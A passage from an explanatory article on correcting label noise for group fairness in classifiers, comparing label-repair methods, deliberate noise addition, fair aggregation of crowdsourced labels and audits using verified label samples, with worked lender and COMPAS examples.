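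The repair also introduced errors that do not show up in the averages. At the 20% noise level, the share of older fraudsters labelled "legitimate" rose from 20% to 40% after repair. Younger applicants' labels had all been correct, but the repair marked 3.7% of the legitimate younger applicants as fraudsters, more than three times the true rate of fraud. The algorithm was moving both groups towards a common share of positives, partly by making correct labels wrong.

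Models trained on the repaired data nevertheless came closer to demographic parity. Compared with models trained on the noisy labels, their ratio of the groups' acceptance rates was on average 150% higher, and they detected slightly less fraud. Resampling the data to equalise the groups' shares of positives achieved similar fairness without changing any labels.

*GFLC* uses the same data and calculates how many labels to change in the same way, but it ranks the labels differently. A label is more likely to change if the model is unsure about the person, if similar people have the opposite label, or if the change would bring the groups' shares of positives closer together. The table gives the AUC of models trained on the repaired labels, measured on clean test data.

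| Labels flipped in older group | *GFLC* | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| 10% | 0.843 | 0.783 |
| 20% | 0.799 | 0.752 |

Acceptance rates under *GFLC* also stayed nearly equal at every cutoff, while those under Fair-OBNC diverged at high cutoffs. However, the comparison is between one chosen configuration of *GFLC* and the average of 50 random configurations of Fair-OBNC. It also includes no model trained on the unrepaired labels, so it is unknown how much the repair helps.

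Both experiments assume that the groups have equal base rates. Because the researchers shuffled the age column, the true labels satisfied demographic parity by construction, and moving the recorded labels towards parity was bound to move them towards the truth on average. Real groups may have different base rates. In the first table, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are truly positive. If every label there were correct, a repair that aimed for equal shares could turn ten of group A's true positives into negatives and ten of group B's true negatives into positives, which would add 20 errors to 200 correct labels. A developer can therefore rely on these methods to recover the true labels only if they already have good reason to think that base rates are equal.

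### Adding errors to balance the groups

Liu and Wang (2021), in *Can Less be More?*, propose adding label errors to the cleaner group until both groups have the same flip rate, which is easier than finding and correcting the wrong labels.

This works well in the lender example. If the lender flips a random 20% of group A's correct labels, the perfect classifier has a measured true positive rate of 80% and a measured false positive rate of 20% in both groups. It then satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds on the recorded labels, and unconstrained training still finds it, so adding the constraint changes nothing. Flipping these 20 labels avoids rejecting ten qualified people, but it makes the data less informative, so training needs more records to reach the same accuracy.

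Liu and Wang prove that equal measured rates guarantee equal true rates when both groups have the same flip rate and the same base rate. If the base rates differ, the true rates can differ even when the measured rates are equal, as in the earlier example. Liu and Wang suggest resampling each group so that half of its records are positive, but this doesn't help, because the measured rates are already calculated separately for recorded positives and negatives.

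The lender also has to know which group has more errors. Liu and Wang infer this from people with similar features. They assume that everyone has the same true label as their two nearest neighbours, so they attribute any disagreement among the three recorded labels to errors. But similar people can differ in whether they reoffend or repay a loan. If one group's outcomes merely vary more among similar people, its labels will look noisier, and the method will add errors to the wrong group.

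### Combining several people's labels

When people assign the labels, a developer can have several of them label each case and take the majority vote. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove that as the number of annotators grows, the gap between groups in the share of positive majority-vote labels rapidly approaches the gap in the true labels, provided that enough annotators are competent. If competent annotators are right at least 75% of the time and the others may be wrong every time, more than two thirds must be competent.

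Majority voting among a small number of annotators can make bias worse. Suppose that each annotator independently has a 60% chance of marking a borderline comment as toxic if it mentions a certain group and a 50% chance if it does not. The gap between the two kinds of comment is 10 percentage points with one annotator, 18 with a majority vote of five and 29 with a majority vote of 15, because voting amplifies any small tendency that the annotators share. In a simulation with mostly competent annotators, majority voting increased the gap when there were fewer than 15 annotators, but the gap approached its true value with more. It did not do so when most annotators were usually wrong.

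Singer and colleagues also present an algorithm, FairCrowd, that enforces demographic parity on the combined labels. It shifts each group's cutoff by the smallest amount that brings the gap between groups within a set tolerance. They argue that even the true labels may be unfair, so the algorithm does not try to recover them. When applied to majority votes on 1,000 COMPAS cases, which crowdsourcing workers had judged in groups of 20, FairCrowd left the F1 score about the same at every tolerance. In most other tests, stricter parity lowered the score.

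Another way to combine labels is to give more weight to accurate annotators. One version in these experiments calculated each annotator's accuracy from the true labels. It performed best on the COMPAS cases, but simple majority voting beat it on a set of online comments, where annotators were reliable and many labeled only a few items.

### Checking a sample of labels

All of these methods replace missing knowledge with an assumption. A random sample of cases with verified labels can supply some of that knowledge directly:

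| Method | What it needs to know | What a verified sample provides |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse formulas, surrogate loss | Error rates in each group | An estimate of those rates |
| Peer loss | The sum of each group's flip rates | An estimate of that sum |
| Reweighting and repair towards demographic parity | Whether true base rates are equal | An estimate of each base rate |
| Adding errors | Which group has more errors, and how many | A comparison of the groups |
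| Combining annotators | How accurate each annotator is | A test of each annotator |

In an audit, measuring the classifier directly on verified labels is often better than correcting for label errors. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of group B's recorded positives and 100 of its recorded negatives in a larger version of the lender example. Using this sample to estimate contamination and then inverting the formulas gives a true positive rate with a margin of error of about 11 points. But the classifier accepts all of the roughly 100 truly qualified people in the same sample, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that its true positive rate is at least 97%. This direct measurement also doesn't require the label errors to be random.

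Auditing an imperfect classifier takes a larger sample. The classifier in the first table has a true positive rate of 75% in both groups. Measuring the gap between the groups' rates to within 10 points takes about 144 verified positives in each group. To find that many positives, the auditor would have to check about 360 people in group A and 720 in group B. Measuring the gap to within 5 points takes four times as many, over 4,000 people in all. A few hundred checks can therefore expose a phantom gap of 20 points but can't confirm that a classifier meets a tolerance of 2 points. Testing whether base rates are equal takes fewer checks, about 150 people per group for a margin of 10 points and 600 per group for a margin of 5.

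Choosing between several available labels may also take only a modest sample, as the test on about 1,000 patients in the health-care data suggested.

Verified labels can also improve training. *GFLC* describes a method by Tjandra and Wiens (2023) for medical records in which an expert reviews the charts of a small subset of patients. The method learns from this subset which kinds of patient tend to have wrong labels, then trains on all the data with weights that reflect those errors. It can therefore handle feature-dependent noise, which a single flip rate per group cannot describe.

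The sample has to include recorded negatives, or it will miss everyone whose illness or crime went unrecorded. A doctor can examine a patient who has no diagnosis. An investigator can check whether an arrest was mistaken, but can't establish that a person with no new arrest committed no crime. Verification can therefore reveal false positives in reoffending records but not missed positives. Researchers can only assume a rate of missed positives or calculate bounds over a range of rates.
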